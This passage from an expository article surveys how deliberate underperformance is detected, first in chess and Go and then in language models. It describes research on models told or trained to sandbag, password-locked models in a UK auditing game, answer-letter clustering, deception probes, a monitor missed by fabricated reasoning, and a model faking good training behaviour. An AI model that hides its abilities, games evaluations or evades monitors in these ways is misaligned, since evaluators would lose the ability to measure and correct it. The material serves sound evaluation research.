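Each statistic misses the cheat that the other detects, so a detector needs both. Turk and Polson built these patterns into the simulation, and the patterns will be less clear in real games. They also looked only for players who were too strong. Testing for deliberate weakness would mean looking for errors in easy positions, and that method would need its own trial.

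How much the errors vary in size matters as well as their timing. Suppose two players each lose an average of 60 centipawns per move over 40 moves. One loses exactly 60 every time, while the other plays 36 perfect moves and four that lose 600 each. The standard deviations are 0 and 180 centipawns. Mixing perfect moves with gross blunders suggests a strong engine with added errors, though weak humans also play reasonable moves between blunders. The mixture is more suspicious if players at that level rarely find the perfect moves.

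A human-imitating model such as Maia can check whether a player's mistakes look human. If it gives them a low probability at every rating, the play probably doesn't come from an ordinary person. This check would not detect Maia itself, or any other program that makes humanlike mistakes.

Thinking time provides evidence beyond the moves themselves. Before Eisma and colleagues' experiment, players said that engines may answer quickly in complicated positions where a person would slow down. *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) describes a network that estimates ratings from both kinds of evidence. In a very fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, it estimated both at about 1460. The average rating was around 1500, and the network had seen few games by such strong players, so its estimates may have defaulted to near the average. A low estimate can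 therefore reflect an unfamiliar kind of game.

### Adding up the evidence

An observer with two models of a player, one honest and one disguised, can compare them move by move. The likelihood ratio of a move is its probability under the disguised model divided by its probability under the honest one. Multiplying the ratios of all the moves gives the strength of the evidence, and with logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

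log(evidence) = Σ log( P(move | disguised) / P(move | honest) )

If the player is disguised, this sum grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models at each move. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln(100), or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the divergence is 0.05 nats per move, reaching those odds takes about 4.6 / 0.05 = 92 moves, a little more than two games of 40 moves.

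A divergence of 0.05 nats is a small difference in play. In a position with two plausible moves, it is roughly the difference between finding the better one 40% and 56% of the time.

The figure of 92 moves is an average. When the divergence per move is small, the sum has a variance of about twice its mean. After 92 moves, the evidence would point the wrong way about 6% of the time. The observer would need about 260 moves to have a 95% chance of reaching 100 to 1.

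The strength of the evidence also depends on what the observer records. The number of errors alone does not distinguish the two players in the table of easy and hard positions. If the observer also notes whether each position was easy or hard, the divergence is about 0.12 nats per move, and reaching 100 to 1 takes about 39 moves.

The probability that a player is disguised depends on how common disguised players are, as well as on the moves. If the moves are 100 times as likely to come from a disguised player as from a weak one, but only one player in a thousand is disguised, the odds of disguise start at 1 to 999 and end near 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

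The calculation also requires a model of the disguised player, which an observer rarely has. Turk and Polson avoid this requirement by measuring how unusual each new game is compared with earlier honest games. After each game, they multiply the running evidence by a factor that averages no more than one for an honest player. The evidence rises after a surprising game and falls slightly after an ordinary one.

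This method also deals with repeated checking. An official who tests an honest player at 20 events, with a 1% false-alarm rate each time, has an 18% chance of accusing the player at least once. Turk and Polson flag a player only when the running evidence reaches 1/α. Whenever they look, and however often, the chance of ever flagging an honest player is at most α. If the logarithm of the evidence grows by c per game, detection takes about

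log(1/α) / c games

With α at 0.01 and heavy engine help, c was 0.313 in their simulation, so the formula predicts 14.7 games, and the median was 14. With moderate help, c was 0.029, so the formula predicts about 158 games. The test flagged none of 400 simulated honest matches of up to 60 games. It caught 98% of the heavily assisted players and 46% of the moderately assisted ones.

The guarantee holds only if the earlier games represent the player's current honest play. Turk and Polson warn that improvement, new openings or a different time limit could make an innocent player look unusual. They also warn that the absence of a flag doesn't prove innocence, since the test misses most cases of slight assistance.

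### Estimating rank from a few games

To estimate rank, Kuboki and colleagues add human-imitating models to Chen and colleagues' strength score. For each rank, they take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the player's moves. A small difference in this mean becomes strong evidence over many moves. If it is 0.20 at one rank and 0.19 at another, the evidence after 92 moves favours the first by about 112 to 1.

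Models of weaker players can help tell even strong players apart. A 7 dan model gives similar probabilities to the moves of 8 dan and 9 dan players, but a 1 dan model separates them better because it gives lower probabilities to the stronger players' moves.

Kuboki and colleagues used the same groups as Chen and colleagues, eleven for Go and eight for chess, and made 500 test predictions for each. The figures in brackets count an estimate as correct if it was at most one group off.

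| Games observed | Correct group, Go | Correct group, chess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% (82.8%) | 32.2% (78.8%) |
| 5 | 64.8% (98.8%) | 58.7% (97.2%) |
| 10 | 79.6% (99.9%) | 74.3% (99.7%) |
| 20 | 91.7% (100%) | 86.2% (100%) |

Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time in Go and 12.5% in chess. But each test drew its games at random from a whole rank group, not from a single player. Mixing players averages out their individual habits, so 20 games by one unusual player may be harder to rank.

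Leaving out the size of a player's mistakes lowered accuracy over ten games only from 74.3% to 72.9% in chess, and didn't lower it in Go. But all the games came from ordinary human play, and the size of mistakes might matter more for a weakened engine.

Neubauer (2024), in *Strength Estimation in the Game of Go*, tested a similar idea by predicting who would win. Neubauer points out that ratings usually need around ten games to become reasonably accurate, whereas an expert can often judge a player from the moves of one or two. The paper's network uses KataGo's internal evaluation of a player's recent moves. Overall, it predicted results about as well as Glicko-2, which uses only wins and losses. It did better for players with few previous games, with an average log-likelihood of −0.55 against −0.64. In effect, it gave the eventual winner a probability of about 58%, compared with 53% for Glicko-2.

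A rank estimate describes the level of the moves, which may be lower than the player's ability. If a 5 dan player chooses moves like those of a 3 kyu player, a good estimator should output 3 kyu. An estimator trained on human games can also give wrong ranks for programs. Neubauer's, for example, placed KataGo's supposed 20 kyu play close to dan level.

Comparing strength estimates from separate games can still expose a player who loses some games on purpose and plays the rest at full strength. Kuboki and colleagues' estimate from a single Go game was at most one rank group off 83% of the time, so repeated jumps of several ranks would be unusual for an honest player. The same comparison would expose an engine that decides at random before each game whether to lose on purpose.

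### Recognising a player by style

A strong player can avoid a high rating by opening a second account. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that the moves may identify the account's owner. Their network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers and averages the lists over 100 games. It compares this average with those of known players, also taken from 100 games each, and picks the closest match.

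| Games used | Candidates | Correct player |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess players, from move 15 | 2,844 | 86% |
| Lichess players, whole games | 2,844 | 98% |
| Larger group of Lichess players, from move 15 | 41,184 | 54% |
| Highest-ranked online players, from move 15 | 2,157 | 31% |

The 86% and 98% figures are for players whose games the network had not seen in training. The network still identified 92.6% of players correctly when all the candidates had ratings near 1900, so it did not rely mainly on differences in strength. Openings help a great deal because people repeat them from memory, but they can also mislead. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues split one player's games by White's first move, the two halves looked on average as different as games by two different people.

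Smaller samples also carry some information about individual style. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted Maia-2 to individual players using 20 games each, which raised its move-matching accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%. On Sogliuzzo and colleagues' measure of style, two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, and sets by different players differed by at least 0.101.

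Matching a weak new account to a strong older one by playing style would show how well the player can play. But McIlroy-Young and colleagues selected their Lichess players for stable ratings and did not test people who were deliberately playing badly. A person's style might still be recognizable in deliberately bad play, or it might disappear along with the good moves.

### When the moves are not enough

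If a strong player chose every move with exactly the same probabilities as an honest weak player, in every position and at every clock reading, each likelihood ratio would be 1. The observer would gain no evidence from watching more games.

No test based on the moves can distinguish disguised players from honest ones if both produce every sequence of moves with the same probability. Such a test flags some sequences and passes others, so it would flag both kinds of player equally often. If it flagged 90% of the disguised players, it would also flag 90% of the honest ones.

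A nearly exact copy is difficult to detect too. A general result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(n × D / 2)

Here n is the number of moves and D is the divergence per move in nats. If D is 0.0005, then after 100 moves the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 16 percentage points. This limit rises with the number of moves unless D is zero.

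Maia 1100 plays better than the people it learned from, but the players in Eisma and colleagues' experiment could hardly tell it from a person.

When the moves don't show whether a weakness is chosen, an observer has to change the conditions or examine how the player works internally. If a program's code or weights are available, researchers can examine them, as they did with probes on Maia-2. An observer could also remove a strength limit or give a person a good reason to win. If the player then does much better, the earlier weakness was not due to a lack of ability.

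### How chess sites detect deliberate losses

Chess sites already have long records of players' games, so they can compare a player's recent games with earlier ones, including games in which the player had a strong incentive to win.

The sites reveal only part of what they look for. According to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the company's system for catching engine users combines over 100 factors from the games. A separate automated system checks for sandbagging, first warning a player and then closing the account. Chess.com keeps the details secret because cheats also read its announcements.

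Lichess's automatic warning is based partly on games lost within a few moves. The forum post *But I'm NOT sandbagging, I naturally lose at rated matches!* quotes it: "You have lost a couple games after a few moves." The player denied losing on purpose, so this may have been a false alarm. A computer can easily spot a very short loss, but beginners also fall into early checkmates or give up after losing a queen.

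The Internet Chess Club also lists resigning games that are not lost as an abuse of its rating system. An engine can check for this by evaluating the final position. The club forbids players to accept repeated wins from someone who is losing intentionally.

Losing streaks, such as the 13 straight losses that led to FIDE's ban, are harder to interpret. A player who faces equal opponents and never draws has a 1 in 8,192 chance of losing the next 13 games. Among a million such players, about 120 would do so by bad luck. A streak can justify an investigation, but on a site with many players, some streaks will be innocent.

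A player's rating history allows a comparison with their earlier play. In the FIDE case, the player's rating had fallen by 400 points. If the old rating still reflected the player's ability, the Elo formula predicts a score of about 91% against opponents at the new rating. A prize tournament in a lower section would test that prediction. According to Outlook India's *Sandbagging In Chess Explained*, sandbagging is a particular problem in the United States, where such sections often offer large cash prizes.

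History can mislead when ability really changes. After a long break like that player's, an old rating can't show how much someone has forgotten.

A new account has no history, so a site can only wait for more games or try to link the account to an older one. *What is a Sandbagger?* counts choosing the wrong skill level for a new account as rating manipulation, along with playing on several accounts.

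A new AI model presents the same difficulty. It has no earlier results, and the developer's previous model may have been weaker or stronger, so its scores are not a reliable baseline. Evaluators can build a record by testing the new model under different conditions. Until they do, a low score might mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it underperformed deliberately.

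## Language models that perform below their ability

Researchers can study sandbagging in language models whose ability they have already measured. They tell or train a model to score badly, then check how close it comes to the requested level and whether anyone can detect that it could do better.

### Aiming for a chosen score

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their general performance. According to Cacioli, they also found that a model, or the people in charge of it, could shape evaluation scores at will. More recent results suggest that people can control a model's scores with precision by training it, but that models control their own scores poorly when only told to do so.

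Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, compared the two approaches on multiple-choice reasoning questions with four options each. They told Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer at a set percentage of their ability. They also trained Qwen on the answers of a smaller model and added a dial that controls how much of this training takes effect:

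weights = original weights + dial × learned change

At a setting of 0 the model is ordinary Qwen, at 1 it is the trained version, and higher settings exaggerate the change. Gan and colleagues measured accuracy at various settings on some of the questions, used the results to choose the setting that should produce each target accuracy, and tested those settings on the remaining questions.

| Requested share of normal accuracy | Claude, told | Gemini, told | Qwen, told | Qwen, using the dial | Target for Qwen |
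|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% | – |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | about 90% | 72.2% | 72% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | about 90% | 55.9% | 54% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% | 35.6% | 36% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% | no result | 23.7% | 18% |

Gemini's last score came from a request for 30%, not 20%.

Requests for slightly lower scores hardly changed the results of the two large models, and requests for much lower scores pushed them far below the target. When asked to score 20%, Claude answered only about one question in eighty correctly. Guessing alone should score about 25%, so a result that low reveals that the model was underperforming deliberately. Even hitting the 20% target would have been a poor disguise, since it is also below chance.

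The dial kept accuracy within about two percentage points of each target down to 40%. Cruder methods of weakening Qwen gave much less control. Raising the temperature lowered its accuracy by at most 13.4 points. Adding random noise to the weights changed accuracy by less than a point at low levels and made it collapse at higher ones, with no usable settings in between.

### Playing a weaker student

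Software for training teachers also needs models that perform below their ability. The model plays a pupil with particular gaps and misconceptions, and the trainee tries to teach it.

In 2024, Benedetto and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to answer exam questions as a student at one of five skill levels. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 90% when playing the best student and 92% with no role at all, and that trivial rewording of the prompt affected the results. An, Wang and colleagues gave three newer models 379 algebra questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, along with descriptions of five students. The models got between 96.8% and 100% right whichever student they were playing, including one described as having low mastery of most algebra.

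*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) found no combination of model and prompt that matched average pupils across subjects and grades. Education Week (2025) reported that, without a grade-level prompt, simulated pupils scored 33 to 40 percentile points above the average real pupil in reading. Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues found in *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning* that examples in the prompt can help.

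Role-playing models are not always too strong. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, had one large model play real students whose results they knew. On a set of third-grade mathematics questions, the simulated pupils scored about 50% and the real ones 83%. On a Brazilian school-leaving exam the error went the other way:

| Students | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
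| Real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| Model told to act as a student | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Model also given the student's history | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Model predicting the student's answer | 15% | 39% | 68% |

The role changed the model's score but hardly made it follow the individual student.

A simulated novice can also get an answer wrong while reasoning like an expert. Jiao and colleagues cite Benedetto's paper and *LLMs Are Too Smart to Be Average* (Guo and colleagues, 2026), which is about controlling proficiency, for the point that simulated novices may retain expert reasoning. How often this happens depends on what researchers count. In tutoring conversations, Jiang and colleagues found that role-playing models made no error on 82% to 93% of the turns where the real student had made a mathematical error.

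*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations in which teachers taught simulated primary-school pupils. Reviewers had marked every reply that didn't fit the pupil's assigned profile. Depending on the lesson, 37% to 67% of the marked replies contained knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had. Another 8% to 12% were too self-aware, for example because the pupil recognised its own misconception. These percentages don't show how often simulated pupils give replies that don't fit their profiles overall, since the researchers chose only conversations with at least one marked reply.

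Xu and colleagues then took replies in which a model had shown too much knowledge and asked it the teacher's question again. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat again showed too much knowledge 62% of the time when it saw only the question, and 70% to 90% of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation. In a science lesson, it did so 22% of the time with the question alone and 33% to 47% with the conversation. More capable models generally made this mistake less often. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made it slightly worse in conversation but slightly better on single questions. A model that convincingly plays a novice on single questions may therefore be less convincing in a longer conversation.

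In the last row of the table above, the model predicts what the student will do next instead of acting as the student. One question asks for the average speed of a pupil who walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The correct answer is 12. The model predicted that the student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, whereas the role-playing versions all answered 12. The real student did get the question wrong. Predicting the mistake requires both the correct method and an estimate of where this student is likely to depart from it.

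Maia takes the same approach in chess by predicting a weak player's move instead of trying to play weakly. But prediction is much less reliable in tutoring. Jiang and colleagues' system reproduced the student's error, matching the kind of knowledge, the step and the cause, in only 32% of cases on one set of conversations and 57% on another.

An and colleagues instead use a program to determine whether a simulated student succeeds. The program stores the probability that the student has mastered each of 864 facts and procedures. For each question, it uses these probabilities to draw at random whether the student can apply the ones required, and a language model then writes an explanation to fit the outcome. Accuracy ranged from 44% for the weakest student to 85% for the strongest. *PS²* (2026) controls proficiency by blending the outputs of a strong model and a weak one, because hand-written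 prompts gave limited and sometimes inconsistent control.

### Wrong answers that crowd onto a few letters

Even when a model's score is believable, its choice of wrong answers may look odd. Cacioli gave three small models 2,000 ten-option questions, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Told to underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.0% | 21.7% |
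| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.0% | 40.5% |

Qwen and Phi barely complied. Llama's accuracy fell sharply but was still twice what guessing would give, so a test that detects deliberate underperformance by looking for below-chance scores would have missed it. An earlier pilot by Cacioli tested the same three models and found no score significantly below chance in any of 12 comparisons.

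Llama's choice of letters was much more revealing. It normally spread its answers almost evenly over the ten letters, but when told to underperform, it chose E on 51% of questions and F or G on another 29%. Cacioli then rotated the options to give every answer a new letter, and Llama still chose E 50% of the time. After the rotation, it was right on 72% of the questions whose correct answer was E and 4% of those whose correct answer was A.

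The first of those two figures suggests that Llama still read the options. If it had ignored them and picked E half the time, it would have been right on about half the questions whose answer was E. It scored 22 points higher than that, which means it was more likely to pick E when E was correct.

The pattern is clearer in the totals than in single answers. Cacioli had planned to call the behaviour position-tracking if Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half the questions, but it did so on only 37%. Only one model complied, and it was explicitly told to do badly. Nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would make an honest model's answers cluster in the same way.

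Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trained model. When the dial matched Qwen's accuracy to the weaker reference model's, Qwen's most common letter had a 46% share, compared with 27% for the reference model's. At the strongest settings, up to 97% of the new errors were the same letter, D for Qwen and A for two Llama models trained the same way. No ordinary model in the comparison group exceeded 30%.

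Most of the effect came from a nearly constant bonus of about 1.14 that training added to the model's score for D. If the correct answer is B and it originally led D by 0.8, the bonus puts D ahead by 0.34 and the model answers wrongly. If B led by 3, the model still answers B. The model therefore misses the questions where it was least sure that D was wrong. The bonus also explains why the dial could not lower accuracy below about 24%, since a model that always answers D is right on roughly a quarter of the questions.

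Much of the lost ability was easy to recover. When Gan and colleagues estimated the bonus and subtracted it on new questions, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%, and D's share fell from 70% to 13%. Jiao and colleagues found something similar when they retrained only Maia-2's final layer.

The dial also failed to reproduce how a weaker model's mistakes vary with difficulty. At equal accuracy, the dialled-down Qwen missed more easy questions than the weaker model and answered more hard ones correctly. The correlation between answering correctly and question difficulty was −0.35 for Qwen and −0.60 for the weaker model. Chess engines with added random errors have the same fault.

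Reading the mistakes one at a time would not have exposed any of this. When people sorted the reasoning errors into categories such as faulty calculation or misunderstanding, the two models' results matched almost perfectly. Counting how often each model chose each answer letter did separate them, but Gan and colleagues also showed that this test fails against someone who prepares for it. On tasks that required a structured command for a software tool, the model had no answer letters to favour, and its errors looked much more like those of a naturally weaker model.

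### An auditing game with five models

An evaluator doesn't usually know whether a model is sandbagging. To reproduce that uncertainty, Taylor and colleagues organised a game between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The red team prepared five models, some sandbagging and some honest. The blue team, of three or four people, had to work out which were which.

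Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Without the password, Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. Of the three honest models, Baobab and Maple had odd but harmless habits, and Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model than it was.

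In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of working time to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. These are the probabilities it gave that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
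| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Its mistakes are more informative than its exact probabilities or its success rate. The probabilities mean little because the rules required at least 90% on every sandbagger, which may have encouraged exaggeration. Five models are also too few for a reliable success rate, since someone flipping a coin for each would get one or none right 19% of the time.

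After the first phase, the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of Llama-3.1-8B, the weak model it imitated. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar gave the correct answer of 11 with the password and 8 without it, while Llama answered 6. An earlier practice game had been easier because one of its sandbaggers had learned from a model that was told to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. Imitating a model that is really weak left no such traces, much as Maia's errors look more human than those of a weakened Stockfish.

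The honest models looked suspicious for many reasons. An AI agent that helped read the transcripts noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on hard science questions and suggested that it might have chosen this level to look neither too weak nor too strong. Yew was a small model and performed like one, but it appeared larger, so the team expected more from it. New prompts, even ones unrelated to the task, such as a set containing Bible verses, raised the scores of some honest models more than Cedar's.

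Asking the models directly worked no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) later asked several ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions and Llama-3.1-8B on six, while three models from Google and OpenAI made no false confessions.

The blue team also built linear probes to detect deception. It told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, added true or false statements, and trained a probe to distinguish the resulting activations. On many tasks, Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher than those of the honest Llama-3.1-8B. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores dropped when they supplied the password, even when they compared only questions with the same outcome, right or wrong.

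But the probes gave false alarms on the harmless habits of Baobab and Oak, and Oak's probe scored no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also says that probes vary between models and transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another. Probing Maia-2 was easier because a program could label every chess position correctly and check every answer, whereas nobody can supply such labels for deception in a model that might be hiding something.

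After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights, hoping it would disrupt the sandbagging before it disrupted the underlying ability. On average, the best score across noise levels was 9% above the starting score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above it on other tasks. This difference was small and varied a lot, so it would be hard to use to detect sandbagging in a single model.

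### Training on a single correct answer

Training worked far better. For each task, the blue team took one correct solution by a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and retested the model on the whole task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, above those it reached with the password. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak improved by 35 percentage points.

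One correct demonstration therefore restored full performance in every sandbagging model. A demonstration sometimes improved honest models too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it, and the honest Llama-3.1-8B gained ten points on a set of reasoning tasks. Nearly all the models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses. Their opponent always made the same replies, so they only had to repeat the game they had seen.

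The task used in the demonstration also mattered. A science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and by 41 points on noughts and crosses. Oak, which sandbagged on one kind of task, did not improve on it after demonstrations of other tasks, so the blue team wrongly became less suspicious of Oak in the second phase.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model, since removing it is easier than detecting it. A company that wants to know how dangerous a model is doesn't first need to know why it scored badly. But it would still need detection to find out whether the model was hiding its abilities and whether the training had worked.

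The result may not hold for every kind of sandbagging. The red team had trained Cedar and Oak to follow a fixed rule, and both came from the same original model. A model that underperforms because of its own reasoning might be harder to restore. It might recognise that it is being trained, perform well during training to avoid being changed, and keep underperforming elsewhere. Or it might be easier to catch, because its reasoning about when and how to fail could appear in its output.

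### How chess and Go differ from capability tests

A chess rating predicts, at least roughly, how a player will do against every opponent in the pool. Language models have no such general rating, though researchers can construct a scale for a particular set of questions. Gan and colleagues used a standard method called item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

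Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is ln(10)/400 for every question, this is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent. A level set on one collection of questions may be wrong on another. Gan and colleagues' dial was accurate to about two points on their own reasoning questions but missed by an average of 14.2 points on two public benchmarks.

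Language models have no single scale of ability like a chess rating, so a sandbagging model has to fake many scores that fit together, which is harder than playing chess at 1500. But an evaluator has less reason to be suspicious when the scores don't fit, since models that aren't sandbagging have uneven scores too. Oak's poor results on one kind of task were not enough to show that it was sandbagging. Games therefore make both holding a consistent level and noticing an inconsistent one look easier than they are for language models.

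Chess researchers also have far more data on weak players, whereas detailed records of students' mistakes are scarce. *StudentSim* (2026) depends on such records because it trains each simulator on those of a real learner. This shortage makes human novices harder to imitate in language than in chess. But it offers little protection against sandbagging, because a model can instead imitate a smaller model, which can generate wrong answers in any quantity.

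Evidence from games overstates how easy it is to detect underperformance in language models, because evaluators have a harder time making up for missing data. A chess site can compare a suspicious player with thousands of honest players of the same rating. Gan and colleagues had only twelve sets of answers from which to estimate how hard each question was, and there may be no honest model of equal ability to compare with the most capable new one.

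Most capability tests have no equivalent of a chess engine that grades every move. Written answers need judges, who can disagree. When Xu and colleagues had four language models classify the simulated pupils' errors, at least three agreed in only 78% of cases, and people had to settle the rest. The fix that worked in the auditing game also needs correct answers, which nobody may be able to write for open-ended research. Methods that rely on the size of each mistake, or on retraining towards known best moves, should therefore work less well on language models than on chess networks. Multiple-choice tests do give evaluators one clue that chess lacks, because a preference for certain answer letters has nothing to do with the subject.

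Programmers set Stockfish's levels, so the engine doesn't need information about how a 1500-rated player plays. A developer who trains a language model to underperform likewise sets the model's level, and the dial shows that the developer can be just as precise. A model that underperforms on its own would have to choose a believable score, judge how hard each question is for others, and keep to its plan across conversations it may not remember.

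Hitting the score alone shouldn't be difficult. A model that knew all 492 of Gan and colleagues' reasoning questions could aim for 60% by giving a wrong answer with a probability of 40% each time. Its score would usually land within about two points of the target:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 492) = 0.022

Claude and Gemini did not come close to this when told to underperform. Even if they had, errors made this way would fall equally on easy and hard questions, which would reveal that the underperformance was deliberate. Weakened engines therefore overstate the control that current models show when they set their own level.

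A model that plans to fail might write down its plan, which a chess engine never does. Taylor and colleagues think that reading a model's reasoning may offer the best chance of detecting deliberate underperformance. But Cacioli reports that in a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, leading models could sandbag by inventing false reasoning, and a monitor reading that reasoning missed it 16% to 36% of the time.

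Even password-locked models are an imperfect match for a weakened Stockfish, because their full ability is harder to measure. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by 35, so the "full" ability depended on the method the researchers used to bring it out. An ordinary model has no password, so the evaluator can only keep trying better prompts and training. If nothing raises the score, the model may be weak, or the evaluator may not have found what works.
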